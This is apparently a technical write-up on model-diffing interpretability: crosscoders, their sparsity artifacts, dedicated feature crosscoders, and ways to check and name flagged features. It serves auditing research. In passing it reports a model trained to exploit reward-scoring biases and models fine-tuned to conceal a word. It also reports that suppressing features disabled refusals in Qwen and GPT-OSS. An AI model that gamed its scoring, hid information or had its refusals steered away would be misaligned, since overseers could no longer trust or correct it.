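When researchers map a new model onto a fixed atlas, a concept the atlas lacks can appear only as a poor match or in the residual. They can instead train a new dictionary, called a crosscoder, on the new model and one reference model together. Because the new model's activations help shape the dictionary, concepts that only the new model has can get their own features.

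Training one dictionary on two models makes sense when one other model is the obvious comparison, such as the version the new model will replace, or when the atlas fits so badly that errors dominate the residual. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering. Comparing the updated model with the previous version might have revealed the change before release.

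A crosscoder takes much more data and computation than attachment. For each pair of models, Jiralerspong and Bricken spent about 24 hours on three data-centre GPUs collecting activations, then another 24 hours on one GPU training each crosscoder on 100 million aligned pairs. Describing the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1. Wu and Che, by comparison, fitted a decoder for a new model on 52,622 tokens. Each pair of models also needs its own crosscoder, so comparing ten models with each other would take 45. If a feature is exclusive to the new model, the other model in the pair seems to lack it, but a third model may have it.

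### The loss and the relative decoder norm

Let $\mathbf{h}^A$ and $\mathbf{h}^B$ be the two models' activations at the same point in a text. A crosscoder computes one strength $f_j$ for each feature from both activations, then uses it to reconstruct both:

$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_j^A\cdot\mathbf{h}^A+\mathbf{e}_j^B\cdot\mathbf{h}^B+b_j\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^A=\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^A+\mathbf{b}^A,\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^B=\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^B+\mathbf{b}^B$$

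ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature has two directions, $\mathbf{d}_j^A$ for model A and $\mathbf{d}_j^B$ for model B. In the original design, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty on active features:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{h}^A-\hat{\mathbf{h}}^A\rVert^2+\lVert\mathbf{h}^B-\hat{\mathbf{h}}^B\rVert^2+\mu\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^A\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^B\rVert\big)$$

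The last term is an L1 penalty, and $\mu$ sets its weight. If a feature helps to reconstruct only model A, its direction in model B should shrink, because a long one would add to the penalty without reducing the error. Researchers therefore sort features by the relative decoder norm:

$$R_j^A=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^A\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^A\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^B\rVert}$$

A value near 1 suggests that only model A has the feature, a value near 0 suggests that only model B has it, and a value near 0.5 suggests that both models have it.

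The measure is sensitive to scale. If two models use a feature equally but one has 4,096 numbers in its activations and the other has 2,880, the norm of the wider model's direction will be about 19 percent larger when the typical entries are the same size. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each norm by the square root of the model's width. Its version also works for more than two models, giving each model a share of $1/M$ when $M$ models use a feature equally. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead rescale both models' activations to the same median length before training.

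### How a shared concept can look exclusive

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for "chat-only" features by comparing chat models with their base models. They identified two ways the L1 penalty makes a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

One is complete shrinkage. Suppose both models represent knitting patterns, but the base model does so more weakly. To simplify, let the feature have a strength of 1 whenever it is active, and let its true contribution to a model's activation have length $c$. Training then chooses a direction of length $y$ that minimises

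$$(c-y)^2+\mu y,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad y=\max\Big(0,\;c-\frac{\mu}{2}\Big)$$

With $\mu=0.4$, a contribution of length 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.8, while one of length 0.15 in the base model shrinks to exactly 0. The relative decoder norm is then 1, and the knitting feature appears to exist only in the chat model. The base model's knitting signal remains in that model's reconstruction error.

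An ordinary SAE trained on the two models' concatenated activations would push the weaker direction toward zero less strongly than a crosscoder does, because its penalty depends on the length of the concatenated vector. If the chat direction has length 1, adding a base direction of length 0.1 increases that length by only about 0.005. A crosscoder penalises the sum of the two lengths, which the same addition increases by 0.1.

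The other artifact, latent decoupling, splits one shared concept into two one-sided features. The table shows the penalty for a knitting feature of strength 1 whose direction has length 1 in both models.

| Solution | Active features | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | 1 | $\mu(1+1)=2\mu$ |
| One chat-only and one base-only feature | 2 | $\mu(1+0)+\mu(0+1)=2\mu$ |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well and have the same loss, so training doesn't discourage the split. Splitting can even free a dictionary slot for another feature. If the two models use the same knitting direction on texts that only partly overlap, an accurate description needs three features: one for the overlap and one for each model's remaining texts. Two one-sided features give the same loss.

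In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only feature, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some pairs, the two features were often active together, as decoupling predicts. But in about 60 percent of pairs, they were active mainly on different texts. In those pairs, the models seem to use a shared direction in different situations, rather than one model lacking the representation.

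### Latent scaling

To find spurious chat-only features, Minder and colleagues test whether a feature's chat direction is also present in the base model's activations. Their test, latent scaling, looks for the multiple of the feature that best fits those activations over many tokens:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\lVert\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{base}}-\beta f_{ij}\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\big\rVert^2=\frac{\sum_i f_{ij}\,\big(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{base}}\big)}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2\sum_i f_{ij}^2}$$

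Here $f_{ij}$ is the strength of feature $j$ on token $i$, and $\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{base}}$ is the base model's activation on that token. The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the ratio of the two is $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it.

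For example, suppose the knitting feature is active on 100 tokens, always with strength 1, and its direction has length 1. The chat model contains the direction at full strength on all 100 tokens, while the base model contains it at half strength on 80 and not at all on the other 20. Then $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is 1, $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is $0.8\times0.5=0.4$, and the ratio is 0.4, even if the feature's relative decoder norm in the crosscoder is 1.

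Computing the ratio on the crosscoder's reconstruction error and on the reconstruction itself, instead of on the full activations, can also help diagnose what went wrong. A high ratio on the error means the cause is shrinkage, while a high ratio on the reconstruction means it is decoupling, where other features carry the concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues count a chat-only feature as genuine if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

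Latent scaling compares a direction from one model with the activations of the other, so it works only if the two models' activation spaces share axes. A chat model and its base model share them at least approximately. An auditor comparing Llama with Qwen, which do not share axes, needs a separate map between their activations before running any such test.

### Limiting the number of active features

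Minder and colleagues address this by replacing the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. In a batch of $n$ tokens, the crosscoder keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^A\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^B\rVert)$ and sets the rest to zero, so on average $k$ features are active per token. Training no longer penalizes long directions, which removes the cause of shrinkage. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a split concept takes up two of the $k$ places.

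They trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. Three pairs were a base model and its chat version, and the other two were a model and a version further trained on medical text or on reasoning. The table shows how many features the norms assigned to the fine-tuned model alone, and how many of those were spurious, meaning their latent-scaling ratio was above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: flagged | L1: spurious | BatchTopK: flagged | BatchTopK: spurious |
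|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK removes most false novelty, but the cut-off on the norms then misses real differences. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 BatchTopK features had ratios below 0.2, compared with only 13 for the L1 crosscoder. The cut-off flagged only 134 BatchTopK features. In the medical comparison, it flagged none, although 13 features had ratios below 0.2. The BatchTopK norms still correlate strongly with both ratios, so an auditor could rank features by their norms and work down the list instead of relying on a fixed cut-off.

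Many of the Gemma features flagged with BatchTopK are easy to interpret. Some activate on requests for harmful instructions, on false statements by the user, or after the model refuses a request. About 40 percent activate mainly on the markers that separate turns in a chat. A crosscoder for two unrelated models could miss these features, because token alignment skips the markers.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much the predictions still differed from the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of 3,176 BatchTopK features closed 50 percent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 percent. With the L1 crosscoder, the half ranked as more chat-specific by norm had no such advantage.

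All the features together closed 78 percent of the gap between the two models near the start of a response, but only 59 percent over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. A list of exclusive features can therefore be accurate and still omit much of what distinguishes the two models.

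### The remaining bias towards shared features

A feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the loss more than a feature that helps with only one. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that lowers each model's error by 0.6, for a total of 1.2. It will displace an exclusive feature that lowers one model's error by 1.0, even though the exclusive feature is more useful to that model. Anthropic compares the result to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French word *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which is a forced label like "chess notation" for a knitting pattern.

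Setting aside some features for what the models have in common can reduce the bias. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) gives each of these features the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty 10 to 20 percent as large as that on the other features. The shared features can then represent common content with little penalty, which leaves more of the other features' capacity for differences.

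Jiralerspong and Bricken go further with the dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC). They divide the dictionary in advance into three parts: $I_A$ for model A alone, $I_B$ for model B alone, and $I_S$ for shared features. Each model passes through only its own part and the shared part, so the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFC}}=\Big\lVert\mathbf{h}^A-\sum_{j\in I_A\cup I_S}f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^A\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert\mathbf{h}^B-\sum_{j\in I_B\cup I_S}f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^B\Big\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

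summed over the training tokens. The auxiliary term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ trains features that have stopped activating to reconstruct whatever the active ones miss. In the main experiments, each exclusive part had 5 percent of 131,072 features, or about 6,550, and the shared part had the other 90 percent.

A feature in $I_A$ has no direction in model B, so its relative decoder norm is exactly 1. Because the design fixes this value, it is no longer evidence that model B lacks the concept.

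### A test with 2,048 known concepts

To check whether the exclusive parts learn the right features, Jiralerspong and Bricken built artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. About 2.5 percent of the concepts belonged only to model A and another 2.5 percent only to model B, 102 in all. For model B, they transformed all the directions with a random affine map to imitate a different architecture. They trained each design on 800 million pairs of activations, with five random seeds, and counted a concept as recovered if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

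The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the usual situation with real models. Every design recovered exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC.

The DFC also usually produced more false positives, which were exclusive features that matched either a concept both models had or no concept at all. This may be because it reserved more places than there were exclusive concepts. If a dictionary of 2,048 features reserved 5 percent for each model, it would have 102 places for that model's 51 exclusive concepts, so at least half of the places would have to hold duplicates, shared concepts or nothing useful. With real models, nobody knows how many places to reserve.

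The comparison may be unfair to the design with designated shared features, because that design gives each shared feature the same direction in both models, and one direction can't fit both after the random transformation. The artificial data are also simpler than real activations, because every concept is either fully shared or fully exclusive and one affine map relates all the shared concepts.

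### Checking exclusivity with a separate map

On real models, ordinary measures of quality do not distinguish the two designs. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the DFC and the ordinary crosscoder both had an FVU of 0.183, and their descriptions were equally accurate. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore devised an exclusivity score that does not depend on the crosscoder:

1. They fit an affine map from one model's activations to the other's on separate data.
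2. They use the map to translate a feature's direction into the other model.
3. They steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one, at increasing strengths, while each responds to three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

The comparison sampled 500 features from each category and kept those with a clear description and a clear effect on the model's output. For the ordinary crosscoder, it used the 500 features with the most one-sided norms for each model. The DFC's exclusive features mostly had high scores, often the maximum of 5, while many of the ordinary crosscoder's scored 1. The DFC's advantage was limited to exclusive features, since the two designs' shared features had almost identical scores.

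A score of 5, the maximum, may mean either that the second model lacks the feature or that the map failed to translate it. A random sample of Llama features with this score includes ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather. The Qwen sample includes ones for leap years, dowries and Django, a common web-programming framework. Both models can surely discuss all of these topics. The score measures whether a representation transfers through one linear map, and a model can have a concept without having a matching direction.

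The published formula may also distort the translation. An affine map sends an activation $\mathbf{h}$ to $W\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}$. A feature's direction is a difference between two activations, so the constant should cancel:

$$\big(W(\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{d})+\mathbf{b}\big)-\big(W\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}\big)=W\mathbf{d}$$

In their appendix, Jiralerspong and Bricken instead translate the direction as $W\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{b}$. If their code does the same, every translated feature pushes the second model partly in the direction of $\mathbf{b}$. This might explain why Qwen began repeating "the user is the user" when steered with a feature about floating islands and also with one about legal time limits, though strong steering often produces repetition anyway. Recomputing the scores without $\mathbf{b}$ would show whether it is responsible.

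### Llama against Qwen, and GPT-OSS against DeepSeek

Exclusive features are most convincing when they control a visible difference in behaviour. In Qwen3 8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives. Suppressing it made Qwen discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which it normally refuses to do, and amplifying it made Qwen defend the government. They also found narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong's political status and China's loans to developing countries.

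One feature found in Llama represented American exceptionalism. Amplifying it made Llama describe the United States as superior to other countries, and at high strengths Llama praised the United States when asked to describe Italy. Suppressing it had no clear effect. Across 30 prompts for each of the two main features, steering strongly changed the answers of the model the feature came from but barely changed the other model's answers.

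An ordinary crosscoder trained on the same pair found one broad version of the CCP feature, but it ranked only 1,898th by relative norm. A feature for American political debate ranked 6,063rd, so an auditor who read only the top thousand features would have missed both.

The second comparison paired OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features in the Chinese models, but they did not expect to find a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they suppressed it, GPT-OSS tried to write out song lyrics and passages from novels that it normally refuses to reproduce, although it made up most of the text. When they amplified it, GPT-OSS refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. The DeepSeek model lacks this feature and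 attempts requests for copyrighted text.

This is the best evidence that the method can reveal a difference nobody was looking for, although the search was partly directed. There were too many features to read, so Claude first selected those that seemed important, using a prompt that listed topics such as censorship, deception, violence and medical misinformation. The prompt also included "other concerning behavioural patterns", but Claude would probably not have selected a strange feature with a harmless description.

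DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B also had a CCP feature, which Jiralerspong and Bricken present as a replication in a separate model. The result shows that the method finds the feature again with a different partner model. It is weaker evidence that independently trained Chinese models share the feature, because this DeepSeek model was built on Qwen3 8B.

### Which features return in another run

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on the Llama–Qwen pair. Three reserved 5 percent of the dictionary for each model's exclusive features and differed only in their random seed. The other two reserved 1 and 3 percent. In the main text, Jiralerspong and Bricken report that an American exceptionalism feature appeared in two of the three runs that differed only by seed. In their discussion of limitations, they count all five runs and report four of five. The appendix lists each run.

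| Feature | 1 percent reserved | 3 percent reserved | 5 percent reserved, three seeds | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Found | Found | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | Found | Found | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| China's foreign loans | – | Found | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong's status | – | – | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan's status | – | – | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | – | – | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
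| South China Sea disputes | – | – | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

Three further features, on Falun Gong, Native American history and conservative political rhetoric, also appeared in only one run.

These counts depend on what qualifies as the same feature. In one run, the CCP feature's description is about Chinese human rights issues, while in another it covers authoritarian governments in general, including those of Russia, Cuba and Ethiopia. One run without a separate Taiwan feature had a broad feature that included Taiwan's status along with Tibet and Tiananmen Square. So some of the disagreement between runs is about how the same material is divided into features, not whether Qwen represents it.

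A single run is not enough for an auditor. If each run has a 40 percent chance of finding a feature, three independent runs will find it at least once 78 percent of the time, or 49 percent of the time if the chance per run is 20 percent. Extra runs can reuse the activations, so each one only requires training the dictionary again and describing the new features.

### What fills the reserved places

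Reserving part of the dictionary for one model can make shared features look new, which is the opposite of the error a nearest-label rule makes when it gives a familiar label to a feature the atlas lacks. Suppose Llama and Qwen both represent knitting patterns, but the shared part of the dictionary has no feature for them. Learning a knitting feature in Llama's exclusive part reduces Llama's reconstruction error, and no term in the loss measures whether Qwen represents knitting too. Real dictionaries leave out many shared concepts, so there are always some that could fill the exclusive part, and the auxiliary term trains idle features to represent them.

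The numbers from the Llama–Qwen comparison fit this account:

| | Qwen's exclusive part | Llama's exclusive part |
|---|---|---|
| Places reserved | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Features still active after training | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Active features with a reliable description | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Features that Claude flagged as important | 251 | 351 |

Most of the 602 flagged features concern topics that both models must handle. In Llama's list, 141 are about sexual content and 96 about violence. The two exclusive parts also contain similar features for hacking, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. When Jiralerspong and Bricken tested prompts on such topics, both models refused in similar ways. They suspect that some of these features were flagged because the dictionary failed to align them across the models, or because the models achieve the same behaviour through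 different internal mechanisms. The political features have no such counterparts, as Llama's part has no feature for CCP narratives and Qwen's has none for American exceptionalism.

An auditor could remove some of the duplicates automatically. Each exclusive feature depends on only one model's activations, so the auditor can run both models on the same texts and correlate each exclusive feature with all of the other model's exclusive features. A strong correlation would mean that both models represent the same thing and that the crosscoder has split it into two features, much as in latent decoupling. Nobody appears to have published this check for DFCs, and it would not catch features that divide the same topic differently.

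Minder and colleagues' experiments suggest that the bias towards shared features has some value. They removed it by using a version of BatchTopK that selected features separately for each model. This version produced more chat-only features and more decoupling, but no more genuine chat-only features, so finding more exclusive features is not necessarily an improvement. The result does not directly contradict the DFC's gains, because Minder and colleagues did not reserve a partition and tested their version on models that share a base.

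Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version can also be difficult for DFCs. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered "mirror features", a problem known from earlier crosscoders, and they leave its cause to future work. Even so, Anthropic suggests that monitoring models as they are updated would be a particularly useful application. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a variant for narrow fine-tuning. In Wu and Che's test with planted objectives, an ordinary crosscoder did worse than the residual dictionary.

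Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features their method marks as exclusive do not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they offer the method as a first screen. They argue that an auditor should accept extra false alarms because missing a dangerous feature is worse. At 10 minutes each, reading the 602 flagged features would take about 100 hours, which is reasonable for an important model. But only five features from this comparison appear in their main results, and nobody examined the thousands that Claude had not flagged, so it is unknown how often the screen misses differences between real models.

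## Checking, naming and adding a flagged feature

A flagged feature is only a candidate for a missing concept, whether it comes from a refused label, a residual or the exclusive part of a crosscoder. Starting with the checks that take the least work removes many false candidates before anyone has to generate and grade text.

| Check | What a failure usually means | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feature active, and does it return with another random seed? | Too little text, or an accident of one training run | Tokens and documents with activity; runs in which it returned |
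| Is it a sum or a fragment of existing entries? | The atlas has the concept at a different grain | The entries, and how much of the feature they explain |
| Does an explanation predict its activity on unseen text? | The explanation is wrong, or the feature has several meanings or none | The explanation, its score and the test passages |
| Does steering with it or removing it change behaviour as expected? | The model may not use the feature at this layer | Strengths, prompts, control directions and side effects |

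The record should include features that fail, or the next auditor will flag them again.

### Activity, seeds and existing entries

Counting how often a feature is active takes almost no compute. The auditor should count documents as well as tokens, because a feature active on 300 tokens of one document may reflect a quirk of that document.

To check stability, the auditor retrains the dictionary on the same stored activations with a different seed. Two runs often split the same information into different features, so comparing directions one by one would reject too many features. A fairer test is to predict the flagged feature's activity from all the features of the new run. If the prediction works but no single feature matches, the information is stable and only its division into features has changed. A feature that does not return should drop in priority but stay on the list, since features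 for rare concepts often appear in only some runs. Retraining is quick for a small residual dictionary, but a crosscoder may need a day on a GPU, so in that case it makes sense to run the next two checks first.

A feature can look new because it is a sum of several entries. Suppose the atlas has perpendicular directions of length 1 for "textile crafts", "abbreviations" and "step-by-step instructions", and the knitting direction is

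$$\mathbf{d}=\frac{\mathbf{a}_1+\mathbf{a}_2+\mathbf{a}_3}{\sqrt{3}}$$

A flagged feature can be an exact sum of three atlas entries and still have a similarity of only 0.58 to each. The auditor has to limit the number of entries in such a sum, because 65,536 varied directions can reproduce almost any vector in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Five might be a reasonable limit, with random directions as a comparison. The entries should also be active together where the feature is active.

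A fragment is a feature that is active on a small part of what an entry covers, as happens after feature splitting. If the knitting feature is active on 400 tokens, and "textile crafts" is active on 390 of those and 9,600 others, the knitting feature is a fragment of "textile crafts". A fragment can still matter. The Lunaria Mousse feature in the earlier example was active only on dessert tokens, so this check would class it as a fragment of "desserts". The auditor should record the broader entry and continue with any fragment that is active in suspicious conversations.

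### Testing an explanation

The auditor first sets aside some of the passages. One language model writes an explanation of the feature from the rest. Another model uses only that explanation to guess which of the set-aside passages activate the feature.

The result depends heavily on which inactive passages the test uses. The figures below are invented and assume tests with 50 active and 50 inactive passages. The similar inactive passages contain chess notation, recipes and other text that activates the nearest atlas entries.

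| Explanation | Accuracy, random inactive passages | Accuracy, similar inactive passages |
|---|---|---|
| "Strings of abbreviations" | 96% | 53% |
| "Knitting patterns" | 97% | 95% |

Random passages hardly distinguish the two explanations, because few of them contain strings of abbreviations. The nearest atlas label should go through the same test. If it predicts the feature's activity as well as the new explanation does, the feature doesn't need a new name.

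When an explanation fails, the auditor can write another but has to test it on new passages. If the passages that activate the feature fall into separate groups, the feature may have several meanings. If every explanation fails, the record should list the feature as unnamed.

### Testing behaviour

As a control, steering tests need a random direction with the same length as the steering direction. They also need an outcome that the steering direction can't produce just by promoting or suppressing a word. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran one test that fails this second requirement and one that meets it. They trained a verbalizer, a language model that turns an activation into a description, together with a reconstructor that turns the description back into an activation. To steer the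 model, they edited a description, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference between them to the model's activations.

One test changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, in the description of a half-written couplet. Claude Opus 4.6 then changed its rhyme about half of the time. But the edited description contained the new word, so steering with it might simply have made that word more likely. In the other test, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model answer with odd numbers more often than a random vector did. Every answer was still a number, so making the word "penalty" more likely would not explain the result.

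Counting how often a model writes "Lunaria Mousse" after someone subtracts the brand's direction is like the mouse test. A more informative test would measure whether the model still promotes a product when the brand's name cannot come up.

Running the steered model on unrelated prompts shows whether steering damages it more broadly. If none of its answers to 100 such prompts changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

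A feature that fails to steer the model may still be real. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a preliminary note from Anthropic by Goel, Kauvar and Turner, links steering to how a feature connects to later parts of the model. A feature with weak connections could represent knitting accurately but have no visible effect on the output. The record should therefore read "no effect found at these strengths" rather than "false".

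### How biologists name unassigned cells

Genomics usually examines rejected items in groups. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *scClassify*, trained a labelling program on a pancreas dataset with four cell types and applied it to another with nine. They then processed the cells that the program left unassigned:

1. They clustered the cells by their gene activity, which gave five groups.
2. For each group, they found the genes whose activity differed from that in the other groups.
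3. They compared these with known marker genes, which identify a cell type by their activity.

| Name given to the group | Marker genes |
|---|---|
| Acinar | PRSS1 |
| Ductal | SPP1, KRT19 |
| Stellate | COL1A1, COL1A2 |
| Endothelial | ESAM |
| Delta | SST |

The names agreed well with the published labels for the second dataset, but the markers came from the same publication as the labels, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

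The delta group may be a false discovery, because Lin and colleagues list delta cells both among the types found in both datasets and among those found only in the second. If the reference did contain delta cells, the program wrongly rejected some of them, and the marker gene revealed the mistake.

A single rejected cell is weak evidence of a new type. Refusal rules reject some known cells, and any rejected cell could be damaged or be two cells that the machine measured as one. These errors should be spread across the known types. If thirty rejected cells resemble each other and share marker genes, they probably have a common cause, but that cause can be a fault in the mapping, as seems to have happened with the delta cells.

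In *Polyphony*, Cheng, Keller and colleagues (2022) try to rule out such faults by improving the map first. Their worked example uses a blood reference from which they removed one rare immune cell type (184 cells). Several groups of cells in the query initially lie apart from the reference. A hypothetical biologist confirms the matches for familiar cells, such as B cells and monocytes, and the program refits the map to them. Most groups then line up, but one remains distant and has different marker genes, which identify it as the missing type. The example illustrates how to use the tool but doesn't measure how often it would succeed.

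### What a group of features would be

For features, a group would be several flagged features active in the same contexts. Suppose two of them are each active in 100 of 10,000 documents. If they were unrelated, they would share about one document, so sharing 60 would be strong evidence of a link. Separate features for stitch abbreviations, needle sizes and yarn weights together would be stronger evidence that the atlas lacks the concept of knitting than any one alone. Near copies of one feature should count only once.

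A group is also easier to find again. Another seed may divide knitting into different features, but the same documents should activate them.

Naming the group is harder than in genomics, because features have no independent list of markers. The closest substitute would be sets of passages on known subjects, such as knitting, crochet and weaving, which the auditor assembles before reading the flagged features. If the group responded to the knitting passages but not the crochet ones, the auditor could name it without relying on its own strongest examples.

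### Verbalizers and a new kind of forced label

A verbalizer seems to offer a quicker way to name a feature, because it can describe a vector without any example passages. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) fed bare SAE directions into a verbalizer built for full activations, and it sometimes gave reasonable descriptions.

Free text can also describe concepts that a dictionary lacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit known biases in how its answers were scored. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned this overall motive, although its training texts did not. An SAE trained on similarly general text yielded features only for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned about the biases. A verbalizer built from a reference model would not have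 this advantage.

Verbalizers also write a description for every vector, so they can force a label onto a concept they cannot express. A fluent description looks more convincing than a similarity score of 0.31.

*SAEVerbalizer* tested whether a verbalizer built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model could describe features from the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions. It first fitted an affine map from each smaller model to the largest. A language model then judged whether each description agreed with the feature's existing label, using three sets of test features.

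| Source of the features | Agreement, verbalizer trained on the same model | Agreement, 27B verbalizer through the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15–36% | 17–39% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38–56% | 32–49% |

Agreement was 52 to 81 percent on the 27B model's own features. Without training as a verbalizer, that model reached at most 2.5 percent, so the descriptions do contain information about the features. Still, more than half of the descriptions made through a map disagreed with the existing labels. The test features had also passed a filter for clear labels, and all three models belong to one family. The experiment does not show what the verbalizer writes about a concept that its own model lacks.

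Two further experiments suggest that the verbalizer would write something plausible. When *SAEVerbalizer* combined a feature for love and enthusiasm with one for coffee, the description was "love of coffee". If a map turned knitting into a mixture of chess and textiles, the verbalizer might likewise merge the two into one plausible description. When the paper reversed the direction of a feature for "lessons learned", the verbalizer wrote "lesson plan", although a reversed direction does not necessarily represent a concept.

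The method also discards a useful warning sign. It adds a mapped feature to the verbalizer's activations $\mathbf{h}$ as

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{W\mathbf{v}}{\lVert W\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the feature's direction, $W$ is the map, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the map loses most of the knitting direction, $W\mathbf{v}$ is very short, but dividing by its length restores what is left to full strength. The verbalizer then describes this small remainder as if it were a complete feature. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about activations, also scales all its inputs to a consistent size. An auditor should record the ratio $\lVert W\mathbf{v}\rVert/\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert$ before scaling and compare it with the ratios for features that map well.

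### What the controls found

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trained small adapters so that a Qwen model could answer questions about short texts from the activations of models in other families (Llama, Gemma and Yi). Qwen's answers from Llama's activations were almost as close to the correct answers as Llama's own (semantic similarity of 0.369 versus 0.379).

In the controls, the original Qwen model did poorly without an activation, and adding a random adapter's output did not help. After fine-tuning, Qwen did much better on classification questions even without an activation, because it had learned what the answers usually look like. It needed the activation mainly to recover specific facts and summaries. A plausible answer can therefore come from the verbalizer's training rather than the vector it was given.

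A verbalizer may also merely reproduce the text that the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with three fine-tuned versions of one model, each trained to conceal a different word. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each version on the same text, so it must have used the activations. An auditor who has both a suspect model and its sibling could use this control.

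The verbalizer may be least reliable for features that represent concepts the reference models lack. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model explains another model's features better when the two are more similar, and the new model differs from the reference models on these concepts.

### What a refusal test would need

A refusal test needs a score that is low when the description is wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five such scores. Asking the verbalizer to state its confidence gave no useful signal. For free text, the best-calibrated measure was agreement among twenty sampled answers. Scoring a list of possible answers was more accurate, but it brings back the original problem that one candidate always ranks first, even when none is correct.

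To build a null distribution, the auditor could send random vectors through the same map and scaling and sample twenty descriptions of each. The auditor would then keep a feature's description only if its samples agree with each other more than the samples for, say, 95 percent of the random vectors do. Like the chance test for nearest labels, this would catch meaningless input but would miss a description that names a related concept instead of the right one. For example, if the map consistently turns knitting into chess, all twenty samples may agree on chess.

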